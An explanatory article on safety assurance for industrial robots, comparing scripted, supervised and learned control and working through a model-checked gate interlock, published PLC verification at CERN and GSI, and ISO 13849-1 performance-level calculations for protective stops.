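# Scripted robot control with human supervision as an alternative to learned autonomy for safety assurance

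## Three ways to control a robot, and what it takes to show that each is safe

There are three broad ways to control an industrial robot. Under scripted control, the robot follows rules, sequences and conditions that engineers wrote in advance. Supervised control adds a person, on site or remote, who approves, corrects or interrupts the robot's actions. A learned controller turns sensor readings into actions using a mapping that engineers trained from data rather than wrote as rules. Safety assurance means giving other people justified confidence, through evidence they can check, that a robot is acceptably safe in a stated use. One proposal is to prefer scripted robots under human supervision wherever a robot could hurt someone, on the grounds that their safety is easier to assure.

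A robot arm might lift goods out of a bin and set them on a conveyor while a worker packs boxes within its reach. Its script could send the gripper to a fixed point above the bin, lower it until a sensor registers contact, switch on the suction, lift the item, check the vacuum pressure and carry the item to the belt. If the pressure is too low, the arm tries again, and after a third failure it stops and lights a lamp. Most industrial handling still works roughly like this. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers teach the robot a fixed sequence of positions and tool commands, which it largely replays with little sensor feedback.

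Under supervised control, the worker might see each proposed pick on a screen and press a button to approve it, or stand by with a stop button while the arm runs. With a learned controller, a neural network receives the camera image and outputs the arm's next movement. Engineers train the network on recorded demonstrations or on the results of many earlier picks. The arm may slow down for a crushed carton even though nobody wrote code telling it to.

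Working robots often combine these methods. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous machine as running a loop in which it senses its surroundings, interprets them, decides and acts. Engineers can build the parts of that loop from conventional components, learned ones or both. In the Amazon package-handling fleet presented in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), a learned model ranks the possible picks, and a further check then tests the most promising ones for collisions. On an electric-motor line in South Korea, Kim and colleagues kept a conventional task scheduler and pre-taught motions for the routine steps. They used learned controllers only for the awkward work, such as threading soft cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance.

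Humans can supervise learned controllers too. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a method for refining a learned controller, an operator corrects the robot during training and triggers an immediate failure signal if it enters a dangerous state. Engineers can also place a learned controller behind a scripted stop or a runtime guard, a separate and simpler mechanism that overrides unsafe actions. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does something like this for learned arm motions.

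### Choosing the action and showing that the choice is safe

Arguments about learned control often merge the question of who or what chooses the robot's next action with the question of what evidence shows that the choice is safe. Knowing how a robot is controlled does not settle whether it is safe. A scripted arm that cannot detect a worker can break the worker's wrist while following its program exactly. A learned arm inside a locked fence may pose little risk to anyone outside if opening the gate cuts its power, even when its engineers do not fully understand its behavior.

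The motor line shows that knowing how a robot is controlled is not enough to judge its safety. Its two arms work without a fence. A neural network processes laser scanner data and slows the arms to 70% of normal speed when something enters a zone around the table. If something enters the inner workspace, they stop. A conventional scheduler chooses the order of the steps, but part of the worker's protection depends on a learned component. Kim and colleagues call that monitor a research prototype and say that certifying it would take more rigorous validation.

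Evidence that a robot works well is also different from evidence that it is safe. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of two picking methods in test cells that resemble Amazon's, with a million picks in each group. The first group used rule-of-thumb planning with a learned ranker. In the second, a further learned model adjusted each pick before the arm carried it out. The robots missed 2.23% of picks in the first group and 1.80% in the second. This is strong evidence about parcels, but it bears on injuries only indirectly. A parcel that falls outside the conveyor can block the cell until a person clears it, so fewer drops presumably mean fewer occasions for someone to approach the arm.

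A robot can choose the wrong action because it misperceives the world or because it makes a bad decision. Its vision system might mistake the worker's grey sleeve for a grey bag, or it might identify the sleeve correctly and still swing the arm through it. McDermid and colleagues analyse the two errors separately, and look for decisions that would be undesirable even if the robot perceived the world perfectly. A scripted robot that relies on a camera can make either error.

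### The vocabulary of a safety argument

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. At the bin, the hazards include the moving arm, a heavy item the gripper may drop, and the gap between the gripper and the bin rim, which could crush a hand. Risk combines how likely an injury is with how severe it would be. Slowing the arm makes an injury less severe and adding a fence makes it less likely, but the moving arm is still a hazard in both cases.

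Under the Regulation, the manufacturer first sets out the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed carton without stopping the arm. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them in a fixed order: safer design, then protective measures, then information and training about any remaining risk. For the bin, a lighter gripper comes before a scanner, and a scanner before a sign. The Regulation requires the supervisor's emergency stop button to back up other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them.

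A safe state is a condition in which the robot presents no unacceptable danger. The arm is usually in a safe state when it is stationary, provided the gripper keeps hold of any heavy carton and the arm has not stopped on someone's hand. Other robots need different safe states. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes case studies in which an underwater inspection robot returns to the surface if its battery runs low or a fault occurs, and a firefighting drone flies back to its starting point or lands at once. A safety function is one whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, such as the protective stop that brings the arm to rest. Engineers use performance levels to grade how reliably a safety function must work.

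The operating domain is the set of places, objects, people and conditions for which someone has argued that the robot is safe. For the arm, it might be closed cartons below a certain weight, steady lighting and one trained packer. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robots, assumes workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. If the owner moves the arm to a shop where children can reach it, the safety argument no longer holds, even though the program is the same. Similarly, McDermid and colleagues note that physically identical humanoid robots could present different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home.

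Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real use. For example, a specification might require the arm to stop within a given distance once a scanner detects a person. An engineer can verify this by tripping the scanner and measuring how far the arm travels before it stops. Validating it means finding out whether that distance suits how people work at the bin, including a rushed packer who reaches in faster than the specification assumed. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only the application, meaning the robot as people use it for a particular task, can be verified and validated as collaborative, so a buyer cannot get this assurance from the arm alone.

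All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The top claim for the bin might be that a trained packer can work beside the arm while it handles cartons below the stated weight. Narrower claims would support it: that the team has found the relevant hazards, that the arm stops in time, and that the gripper never travels past the conveyor. Each needs its own measurements, test records or reviews. Deciding how much evidence is enough is still partly a matter of judgement, and McDermid and colleagues concede that their method, like existing standards, is not precise about it. Six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the question at a workshop in 2024. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that participants wanted evidence including guarantees that operators can intervene when needed, and tests showing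 that the AI and the safety system are independent.

### What the supervising person does

"Human supervision" covers very different jobs. One supervisor stands at the bin and must approve every pick before the arm moves. Another watches the arm run and can interrupt it. A third may be in a different building, busy with other robots, and hears from this one only when its software requests help. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as a level in an automation scale on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, at which the computer gives a human limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.

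These jobs differ most when the supervisor does nothing. Picking stops and the warehouse loses time if the supervisor has to approve each pick, but it continues without the safeguard if the supervisor is only watching. Lapses in attention therefore matter more when the job is watching, although a person who approves hundreds of picks an hour may also stop looking at them.

Warehouses already use on-call help at scale. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a remote worker hears a beep, sees a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty". This is remote assistance, in which the person advises and the robot keeps control of its own motion. Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop* reports more than seven years in production and nearly two billion picks for the system. That is the company's own figure, and a count of picks doesn't measure injuries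 or near misses. Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* also describes the vision software behind the picks as an AI platform, so this is not a record of pure scripting.

Another weakness of help on request is that the robot must detect its own trouble. On the motor line, 2 of 324 cable operations failed because the software registered a successful insertion too early, leaving the cable badly seated. Because the software had recorded both insertions as successful, the robot could not have asked for help. The operator found both faults later, during routine quality inspection. Later inspection is enough to catch a loose cable, but it would come too late to protect someone with a hand in the bin.

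A single scale from "manual" to "autonomous" leaves out a good deal, because the person's job varies separately from the machine's. Shneiderman (2020) treats the degree of automation and the degree of human control as separate dimensions, and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, likewise classifies robots by how the machine generates its behaviour, not by how attentive the operator is.

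### The proposal and the opposing claim

The first argument for scripted control under supervision is that an engineer who did not write the program can read it, find the line that moves the gripper over the conveyor, and check the condition that guards it. The program also does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs, so a test is evidence of how it will later behave with those inputs. When something happens that the rules do not cover, such as a bag of flour bursting, the arm stops and a person deals with it, so nobody has to trust a machine's guess about a situation its makers never considered.

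Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that safety approval assumes the approved system will never change, which is why aircraft autopilots do not learn. He added that nobody can examine a trained neural network and discover why it made a particular decision. His argument about change applies only to systems that keep learning in use. If engineers freeze a network after training, it can behave as repeatably as a script, and the main advantage of scripts is then that people can read them, which is still a substantial advantage. Kolhar, who tests humanoid robots for the manufacturer Figure AI, accepts that listing test cases does not work for the most autonomous learning robots, because they can behave in too many ways to list.

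The opposing claim is that this arrangement's safety depends on predictable surroundings and an attentive person. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway among automated systems with good safety records, but the railway has barriers to keep people off the tracks and signals to control the traffic. A robot handling a bin of mixed goods beside a busy worker has no such predictable surroundings, and each new situation requires another rule. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of control methods, finds that classical controllers are transparent for individual behaviours but grow more complex as contacts and situations multiply. Even Jorgen Pedersen, who had a commercial interest in supervised robots as chief executive of the robot maker RE2 Robotics, recommended them in Wevolver's *The Role of Supervised Autonomy in Mobile Manipulation*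 only for sites closed to the public and staffed by trained people.

The European Union's Regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and supervising a reliable robot arm is much like that. McDermid and colleagues suggest, mainly from experience with cars, that control shared between human and machine may carry more risk than fuller autonomy, because supervision and handover are hard to do well. If they are right, the decision to add a human supervisor to a scripted robot also needs evidence to support it.

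## How a scripted robot program is written and checked

How easily people can read and check a scripted program depends on its form. Engineers mostly use taught waypoints, sequential programs, finite state machines and behaviour trees, often in combination.

A programmer teaches waypoints by steering the arm to each position with a teach pendant, a portable control device, and recording the position. The programmer may be standing within the arm's reach, so OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US workplace safety regulator, calls for speeds of 250 millimetres per second or less. Anyone can check the recorded path by watching the arm replay it slowly, but a reviewer cannot tell from the coordinates whether a point sits high above the bin to clear a cable or because the programmer happened to stop there.

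A sequential program adds conditions, loops and sensor readings. *On reverse-engineering the KUKA Robot Language* (2010) describes a Pascal-like language for writing such programs on KUKA's industrial arms. A reviewer can read a program from top to bottom, but the controller does not process it strictly in that order. It keeps two program counters, and the second usually runs ahead of the first to plan coming motions. A program can also declare an interrupt, such as one that brakes the arm when an input switches off, and the reviewer has to remember it while reading lines that do not mention it.

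A finite state machine lists the situations a robot can be in, called states, and the conditions that move it from one to another. The reviewer can check what happens in each state if the vacuum fails, but this gets harder as the number of states grows. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), a study of open-source robot software, notes that complex and changing surroundings quickly make state machines unmanageable.

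A behaviour tree arranges tasks in a hierarchy. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick travels down from the root. Control nodes direct it to particular tasks, and each of those tasks returns success, failure or "running". People can read one branch without reading the rest. However, *Behavior Trees in Action* found that the languages for writing these trees are not fully specified and are left for projects to extend as needed, so a reviewer needs the software library's documentation as well as the diagram. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) compared behaviour trees with state machines in open-source projects and found similar patterns of structure and code reuse, which suggests that choosing a tree does not by itself make a program easier to review.

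### A pick-and-place cell with one gate

Suppose the arm from the bin example now works behind a fence with a single gate. Its program is a state machine with six states, running on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a fixed cycle. In each cycle, or scan, the PLC copies all the sensor inputs, runs the program on that frozen copy and then sets all the outputs (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC-PLC+*). A scan typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds.

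| State | Arm | Next state | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Still | Approach | An item is waiting and the gate is closed |
| Approach | Moving | Grip | The gripper touches the item |
| Approach | Moving | Fault | The gate opens |
| Grip | Still | Transfer | The vacuum reaches the required pressure |
| Grip | Still | Fault | The third attempt fails |
| Transfer | Moving | Release | The arm reaches the conveyor |
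| Transfer | Moving | Fault | The gate opens |
| Release | Still | Idle | The item has left the gripper |
| Fault | Still | Idle | The gate is closed and someone presses reset |

"The gate opens" means the gate was closed at the previous scan and is open at this one. If two conditions hold at once, the move to fault takes priority, and if none holds, the program stays in its current state. In the fault state, the suction stays on so that the arm does not drop the item. The conditions involving the gate are interlocks, which block an action until something else is true.

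The property to check is that the arm never moves while the gate is open. An engineer would write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, as □¬(moving ∧ open), where □ means "always". Six states and two gate positions give twelve combinations, and the property forbids two of them, approach and transfer with the gate open. The check finds every combination the program can reach from its starting point.

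The arm starts in idle with the gate closed. One scan later, it can be in idle with the gate closed or open, or in approach with the gate closed. From approach, it can stay there, go on to grip, or go to fault if the gate opens. The arm is never in approach with the gate open, because it enters approach only when the gate is closed and leaves as soon as the gate opens.

No rule covers the gate opening during grip, while the arm stands still and the vacuum builds up. If a worker opens the gate then, the program still moves to transfer once the vacuum reaches the required pressure. The fault rule in transfer does not respond, because the gate was already open when the movement began. The arm swings across to the conveyor with the worker inside the fence.

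Eleven of the twelve combinations are reachable, including this forbidden one. The program is missing a transition from grip to fault when the gate is open. After the engineer adds it, a new search reaches nine combinations, none of them forbidden. The transition was easy to omit because a gate rule seems unnecessary in a state where the arm does not move. A tester who opened the gate during each movement would have passed the program both before and after the repair.

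### What the check proves and what it assumes

Model checking software can do this search automatically for much larger programs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as exploring every possible execution of a model, which either confirms that the property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. The sequence from idle to transfer with the gate open is a counterexample.

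Some tools prove less than this suggests. Dantas and colleagues distinguish a proof for all scans from a bounded check, which covers only the first k scans and so misses a fault that takes k + 1 scans to develop. One way to prove a property for all scans is induction. The tool shows that the property holds in the first k scans, and then that whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it holds in the next. For the repaired cell, k = 1 is enough. The cell starts with the arm still, and from any combination in which the arm is still or the gate is closed, every rule leads to another such combination, so the program can never reach a forbidden one.

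Such a proof covers only the property that someone thought to write down. The repaired program has another flaw, which never violates the gate property. If the gate opens during transfer, the arm stops with a carton hanging from the gripper. Once someone closes the gate and presses reset, the program returns to idle and then to approach, and the arm may press that carton into the bin.

The proof also applies only to a model. In the table, "moving" means that the program commands motion, but a real arm travels some distance after the command ends. The model also assumes that the gate switch reports the gate's state correctly. Simplifying the robot's surroundings can make the model inaccurate too. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) describes a check of several mobile robots on a floor divided into grid cells. Above a certain speed, a robot could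 cross a whole cell between two sensor scans, and the verified model no longer described its behavior.

Some researchers try to narrow this gap by using one description for both checking and execution. A model checker can check the models in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025), and the robot can run them directly. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present a tool that checks a behaviour tree and generates working code from the same source. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) instead added monitors to a simulated Mars rover to test during operation whether the model's assumptions hold. A monitor checks only the run in progress, so it can report a broken assumption but cannot rule one out in advance.

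The other limit is the number of possible states. Adding a single 16-bit timer, which can hold 65,536 values, would turn the cell's twelve combinations into 786,432. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) calls this growth, known as state explosion, potentially crippling, although various techniques can keep it in check.

### Published checks of real programs

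One of the most detailed published examples is a larger version of the gate problem at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A network of PLCs controls access to the Super Proton Synchrotron, an accelerator with 16 access zones. The network must stop the beam when a hazardous event occurs and keep the doors shut while the beam is on. The design document contains 106 formulas for 29 program modules. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned formulas of this kind into properties and checked them with PLCverif, CERN's own tool (*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, 2022).

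One of the modules checks whether the doors and emergency handles in a group are all in a safe position. It is equivalent to about 700 lines of code, and its inputs and settings allow roughly 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations, far more than anyone could test. The tool proved all 16 properties, one for each group, in 41 seconds. Another module, equivalent to about 1,200 lines, decides when the accelerator may switch between beam and access modes. Here the tool found several discrepancies. In one case, the formula in the documentation lacked a variable. In another, the program's conditions for releasing an access key lacked variables, and the engineers corrected the program before the system went into service.

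This is good evidence that model checking can find faults in working safety software that experts struggle to spot in review. It does not show that the whole access system is safe, because Fernández and colleagues checked modules one at a time and ran into state explosion with other modules.

A later project applied formal verification to a complete program, the access system for an accelerator facility at GSI, a research centre in Darmstadt. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) report that the team made the program fully meet its formal requirements. Part of the proof relies on reconstruction, because the program uses functions whose inner workings the manufacturer, Siemens, keeps hidden. For one of these functions, the team simulated its behaviour over six series of 25 cycles, wrote a replica of about 100 lines and confirmed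 that the two matched. This confirmation covers only the simulated situations, so it is weaker than knowing the original code.

Across several CERN projects, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. The program did what its engineers wanted, but the written requirement did not capture it. This complicates the claim that scripts are easy to assure because people can read them. A reader can judge a program only against a statement of what it should do, and in these projects that statement was most often at fault.

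In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) modelled an assembly robot arm as 14 state machines, including the behaviour tree that controls it. The robot had to move a block or, if the move failed, start its recovery routine in time. The model met this requirement with an estimated probability of only 0.499, because the tree checked whether the block had fallen only before starting to move it, and in the model the block fell half the time. When the team replaced one control node with a type that keeps checking during the movement, the estimated probability rose to 1. Here the method simulated enough runs to estimate the probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, so a result of 1 still leaves room for about one failure in a hundred. The 50% drop rate was a modelling choice and does not describe how often real blocks fall.

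### From hazard to test

Model checking is one piece of evidence in a longer process that begins with hazard analysis. For the gated cell, the team would note that the moving arm could strike someone inside the fence. OSHA recommends a risk assessment at every stage, from design to maintenance, and cites Swedish and Japanese studies of robot accidents, many of which happened during installation, testing and programming. The team therefore has to consider the programmer with the pendant as well as the worker who opens the gate during production.

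The team derives safety requirements from the hazard. One might be that the program must not command motion in any scan in which the gate reads as open. Another might be that the arm must stay stopped after the gate closes until someone presses reset.

In the design step, engineers decide where to put the rule. If they repeat the gate condition in every state, they can easily leave it out of one, which is the error the check found. A single rule that runs before all the others and switches off motion whenever the gate is open is easier to review and also covers states added later. In practice, a separate safety function would normally enforce the stop as well.

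Someone other than the programmer should then review the design and code. At GSI, separate teams wrote the requirements, wrote the program and verified it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trace this separation to IEC 61511, a safety standard for the process industry.

Unit tests check one module at a time, usually on a simulator, where an engineer can force the gate input open in each of the six states. Integration tests run the PLC, robot controller, gripper and conveyor together, because a fault in one machine can set off a response in another. OSHA warns that the breakdown of a conveyor, clamp or sensor can cause unexpected reactions even when everything is working as designed and validated.

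Commissioning repeats the important tests on site, before the first start-up, with the real power supply, neighbouring machines and surroundings. After that, the owner has to control changes. OSHA suggests regular performance tests and a checksum, a short code computed from the safety settings that changes if any of them does. A new checksum shows that a setting changed but not whether the change was safe. If engineers add a seventh state for changing the gripper, they need to repeat the search of reachable combinations, because the new state creates new routes into the old states.

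Compilers, which turn the program into machine code, can also introduce changes. Sjoerd van der Zwaan, chief product officer of Solid Sands, argues that manufacturers can no longer freeze these tools after approval, because security patches and compiler updates keep arriving, and that the European Union's new machinery rules call for continuing evidence. His company sells compiler tests, so he has a commercial interest in making this argument.

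A traceability record connects all these steps. For the gate, it would link the hazard of a moving arm to the requirement about motion, the requirement to the rule in the program, and the rule to the unit test, the model-checked property and the measurement on site. An assessor can follow the links forward to see whether every hazard has a test, and an engineer who wants to delete a rule can follow them back to find out why it is there. However, complete links do not guarantee adequate tests. The original program's record would have looked complete if it had linked the gate requirement to passed tests in approach and transfer.

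### When a repeatable program does something unexpected

A script behaves repeatably only when its inputs repeat. On a working robot, those inputs include the timing of each signal, which is rarely exactly the same twice. According to OSHA, a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, but complex programs contain movements so infrequent that workers may not expect them. One program may also call another that runs at a different speed.

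Rules that are sensible separately can conflict. In an example from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, one requirement switches an output on in response to one signal and another switches it off in response to a second signal, but neither covers both signals arriving together. The PLC then applies whichever rule comes later in the code, so reordering the two blocks to tidy the file changes how the machine behaves. They also describe a state machine in manual mode that could receive requests for automatic and forced mode at once, with no rule for which took priority.

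Sensor noise causes similar trouble. If the cell's vacuum reading fluctuates around the required pressure, a single high value can start the transfer with a poor seal. Engineers can require several good readings in a row, but the counter for this adds more combinations to check.

The order of events is harder to control when several pieces of software run at the same time, which is called concurrency. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, examined 121 faults in ten open-source projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages. Of these faults, 83 arose between software components, including 12 from poor synchronisation. In one case, a navigation program crashed because it deleted an old map when a new one arrived, while a laser reading triggered code that was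 still using the old map. In another, a cancel request from the user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving after it had hit an obstacle. That fault matters for supervised control because a person who presses cancel relies on the same software. Chen and colleagues sampled bug reports found largely by keyword, so their counts do not measure how often factory robots fail.

A robot's timing can change even when its own code does not. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes two versions of the component that decides which piece of code runs next. The older version checks continuously for expired timers, while the newer one checks only at set points, so updating the framework may invalidate earlier timing tests. A PLC avoids many of these problems by freezing its inputs and running one program in a fixed order. The argument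 from predictability is therefore stronger for a small PLC program than for a robot running many ROS components, although both are scripted.

Even a robot running a simple script can move when the person next to it doesn't expect it to. In an accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding, servicing during automatic operation and a failure to consider locking out the power as possible causes, but does not list a programming error.

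## Safety functions that slow or stop the robot

The cell in the sensor-cleaning accident apparently had no safeguard that would override the program and keep the arm still while a person was within reach. In industrial practice, a few safety functions do this separately from the task program, and most of the safety claim depends on them.

In the gated cell, a separate protective stop would disconnect the motors whenever the gate was open, even if the task program had no rule about the gate. The claim that the arm cannot strike someone who walks through the gate would depend on a gate switch, a small amount of logic and the contactors, which are heavy-duty relays that cut the motors' power. Engineers could rewrite the task program every week without justifying that claim again.

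A safety stop works only if the task program cannot interfere with it. *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that when a safety function shares a controller with other software, engineers must show that the other software cannot block or delay the safety function. For example, they can use a dedicated safety processor and build the safety logic from certified blocks.

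Because of this separation, a fenced cell can protect people equally well from a scripted arm and a learned one. The choice of controller matters more when people share the space with a moving arm, or when stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a drone in flight. A safety function covers only the hazard its designers had in mind, so the gate stop does not protect people from a carton that flies over the fence.

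### Four functions and their default levels

Part 1 of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, covers the arm, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished cell, and an annex to its 2025 edition lists safety functions with a default performance level for each. The table draws on IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by Matthias Umbreit, who works on robot safety standards.

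| Safety function | What triggers it | Required result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a gate switch or scanner, detects a person | The hazardous functions linked to that safeguard cease | PL d |
| Enabling function | A worker releases a hand-held switch, or grips it too hard | Protective stop | PL d |
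| Reduced speed | A worker selects the manual mode for teaching | Speed stays within the limit set for the application, at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

The enabling function is mandatory only under certain conditions, while the other three functions are always mandatory. The emergency stop probably has a lower default grade because it backs up the other safeguards. Its grade covers the equipment from the button to the motors and does not measure whether anyone will notice the danger and press the button in time.

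Enabling devices and reduced speed protect people who have to be inside the fence while the robot has power. In one accident described by OSHA, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker, possibly because the worker had no teach pendant with an enabling device. With such a device, the arm moves only while the worker holds the switch in its middle position, so a startled worker stops it by letting go or clenching. At a reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the arm takes two seconds to travel half a metre, which gives the worker some time to react.

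The new edition also requires a normal stop, for use at the end of a shift, for example. This stop must bring the robot to rest safely without releasing a load. One aim, according to IBF Solutions, is to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

### How engineers grade a safety function

Another standard, ISO 13849-1, defines performance levels. Engineers apply it to one safety function at a time, covering everything from the sensor to the part that cuts the power.

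The first step is to set the required performance level (PL), which depends on three judgements from the risk assessment: whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people enter the danger area seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. At the gate, a blow from the arm could cause serious injury and workers go in many times a day, but they can see the arm and have room to step back, so the required level is PL d. If the cell were too cramped for anyone to get out of the way, the required level would be PL e, so assessors who disagree about floor space can set different levels for the same cell.

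Next, they choose one of the standard's five architecture categories. In Categories B and 1, a single chain of parts, called a channel, runs from sensor to power switch, so one dangerous fault can disable the stop. Category 2 adds periodic tests of that channel. Category 3 has two channels, either of which can stop the robot if the other fails. Category 4 also has two channels, with diagnostics good enough to keep undetected faults from accumulating.

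The mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTFD, measures how reliable each channel's parts are. Only failures that prevent the stop count. A gate switch that sticks in the "closed" position is dangerous, while one that sticks in the "open" position merely halts production. For a part that wears with use, manufacturers give a figure called B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of such parts have failed dangerously. With n operations a year,

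MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n)

The failure rates of the parts in a channel add up, so

1 / MTTFD(channel) = 1 / MTTFD(part 1) + 1 / MTTFD(part 2) + …

A channel's mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) depends heavily on how often it is used. Lundteigen gives the example of a door switch and contactor that stop a circular saw. If someone opens the door once a day, the channel's MTTFD is 49,814 years. If someone opens it every minute for 16 hours a day, the MTTFD falls to 52 years. These figures express failure rates, not how long a switch is expected to last. Under the standard, an MTTFD of 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 is medium and 30 to 100 is high.

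Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself, for example by comparing two switches that should agree. Coverage from 60% to below 90% is low, from 90% to below 99% medium, and 99% or more high. The average coverage for a channel gives more weight to the parts that fail more often.

This classification can decide whether a design passes. The saw door in Lundteigen's example needs PL d and has an average diagnostic coverage of 73.6%. She calls this medium and concludes that a single tested channel (category 2) is acceptable. But 73.6% is low by the ranges in her table, and a category 2 design with low coverage reaches at most PL c. The saw would need better diagnostics or a second channel to reach PL d.

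Engineers then consider common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels. Heat in a shared cabinet, a voltage surge or the same wiring mistake made twice could do this. The standard provides a checklist of countermeasures for categories 2, 3 and 4.

Together, these quantities give the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, or PFH. The last column of the table converts each band into years of continuous operation.

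| Performance level | PFH (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

### A two-channel stop for the gate

Suppose workers open the gate 160 times a day on 250 days a year, or 40,000 times a year. The protective stop has two identical channels, each with a switch, a logic unit and a contactor. With invented but plausible component figures, the MTTFD values are:

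- switch: 800,000 / (0.1 × 40,000) = 200 years
- contactor: 400,000 / (0.1 × 40,000) = 100 years
- logic unit: 100 years
- whole channel: 1 / (1/200 + 1/100 + 1/100) = 40 years

One dangerous failure in 40 years is a rate of 2.85 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If diagnostics detect 60% of these failures and stop the robot, the rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ, is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a single channel, λ would be the PFH of the whole function, which is in the PL c band.

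For two channels, ISO 13849-1 lets engineers use a formula from a related standard, IEC 62061:

PFH = ((1 − β)λ)² × T + βλ

Here β is the share of failures that disable both channels at once, and T is the time between full inspections or renewals. The first term covers separate failures. Either channel may fail first and go unnoticed, and the function is lost when the other one fails too, which becomes more likely as T grows. The second term covers common causes. With β at 5% and T at 20 years, or 175,200 hours,

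PFH = 2.06 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.57 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is about one dangerous failure in 430 years, which is within PL d. Duplicating everything in a second channel makes the stop only about four times as reliable, because one channel has plenty of time to fail unnoticed over 20 years.

A full inspection every year would reduce the separate-failure term to about 0.10 × 10⁻⁷ and the total to 0.67 × 10⁻⁷, 85% of it from common causes. That total falls in the band for PL e, but a category 3 design with low coverage is still limited to PL d. If the cell keeps running after the diagnostics find a fault, the engineer has to count detected failures as well. With the 20-year interval, the result then rises to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the stop drops to PL c. A maintenance manager who keeps production running with a warning light on can therefore undo the benefit of the second channel.

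The formula also assumes that parts fail at a constant rate, which users have to verify for their own system, according to a summary of a draft ISO report on such formulas. Worn contacts fail more often than new ones, and the contactors in this example would reach 400,000 operations in ten years, so the owner should replace them by then.

PFH covers random hardware failures but not mistakes that were in the system from the start, such as a wrong setting copied into both channels or a scanner zone that misses a corner. ISO 13849-1 addresses these systematic failures through rules for software, design and testing. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, covers them alongside component reliability. A PFH calculation also would not measure how often a neural network mistakes a person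 for background, so it could not certify the learned monitor on the South Korean motor line.

### How early the robot has to start stopping

A reliable stop can still come too late. Without a fence, the robot can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

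S_h is how far the person walks before the robot stops, S_r is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C, the intrusion allowance, is how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots that is now part of ISO 10218-2.

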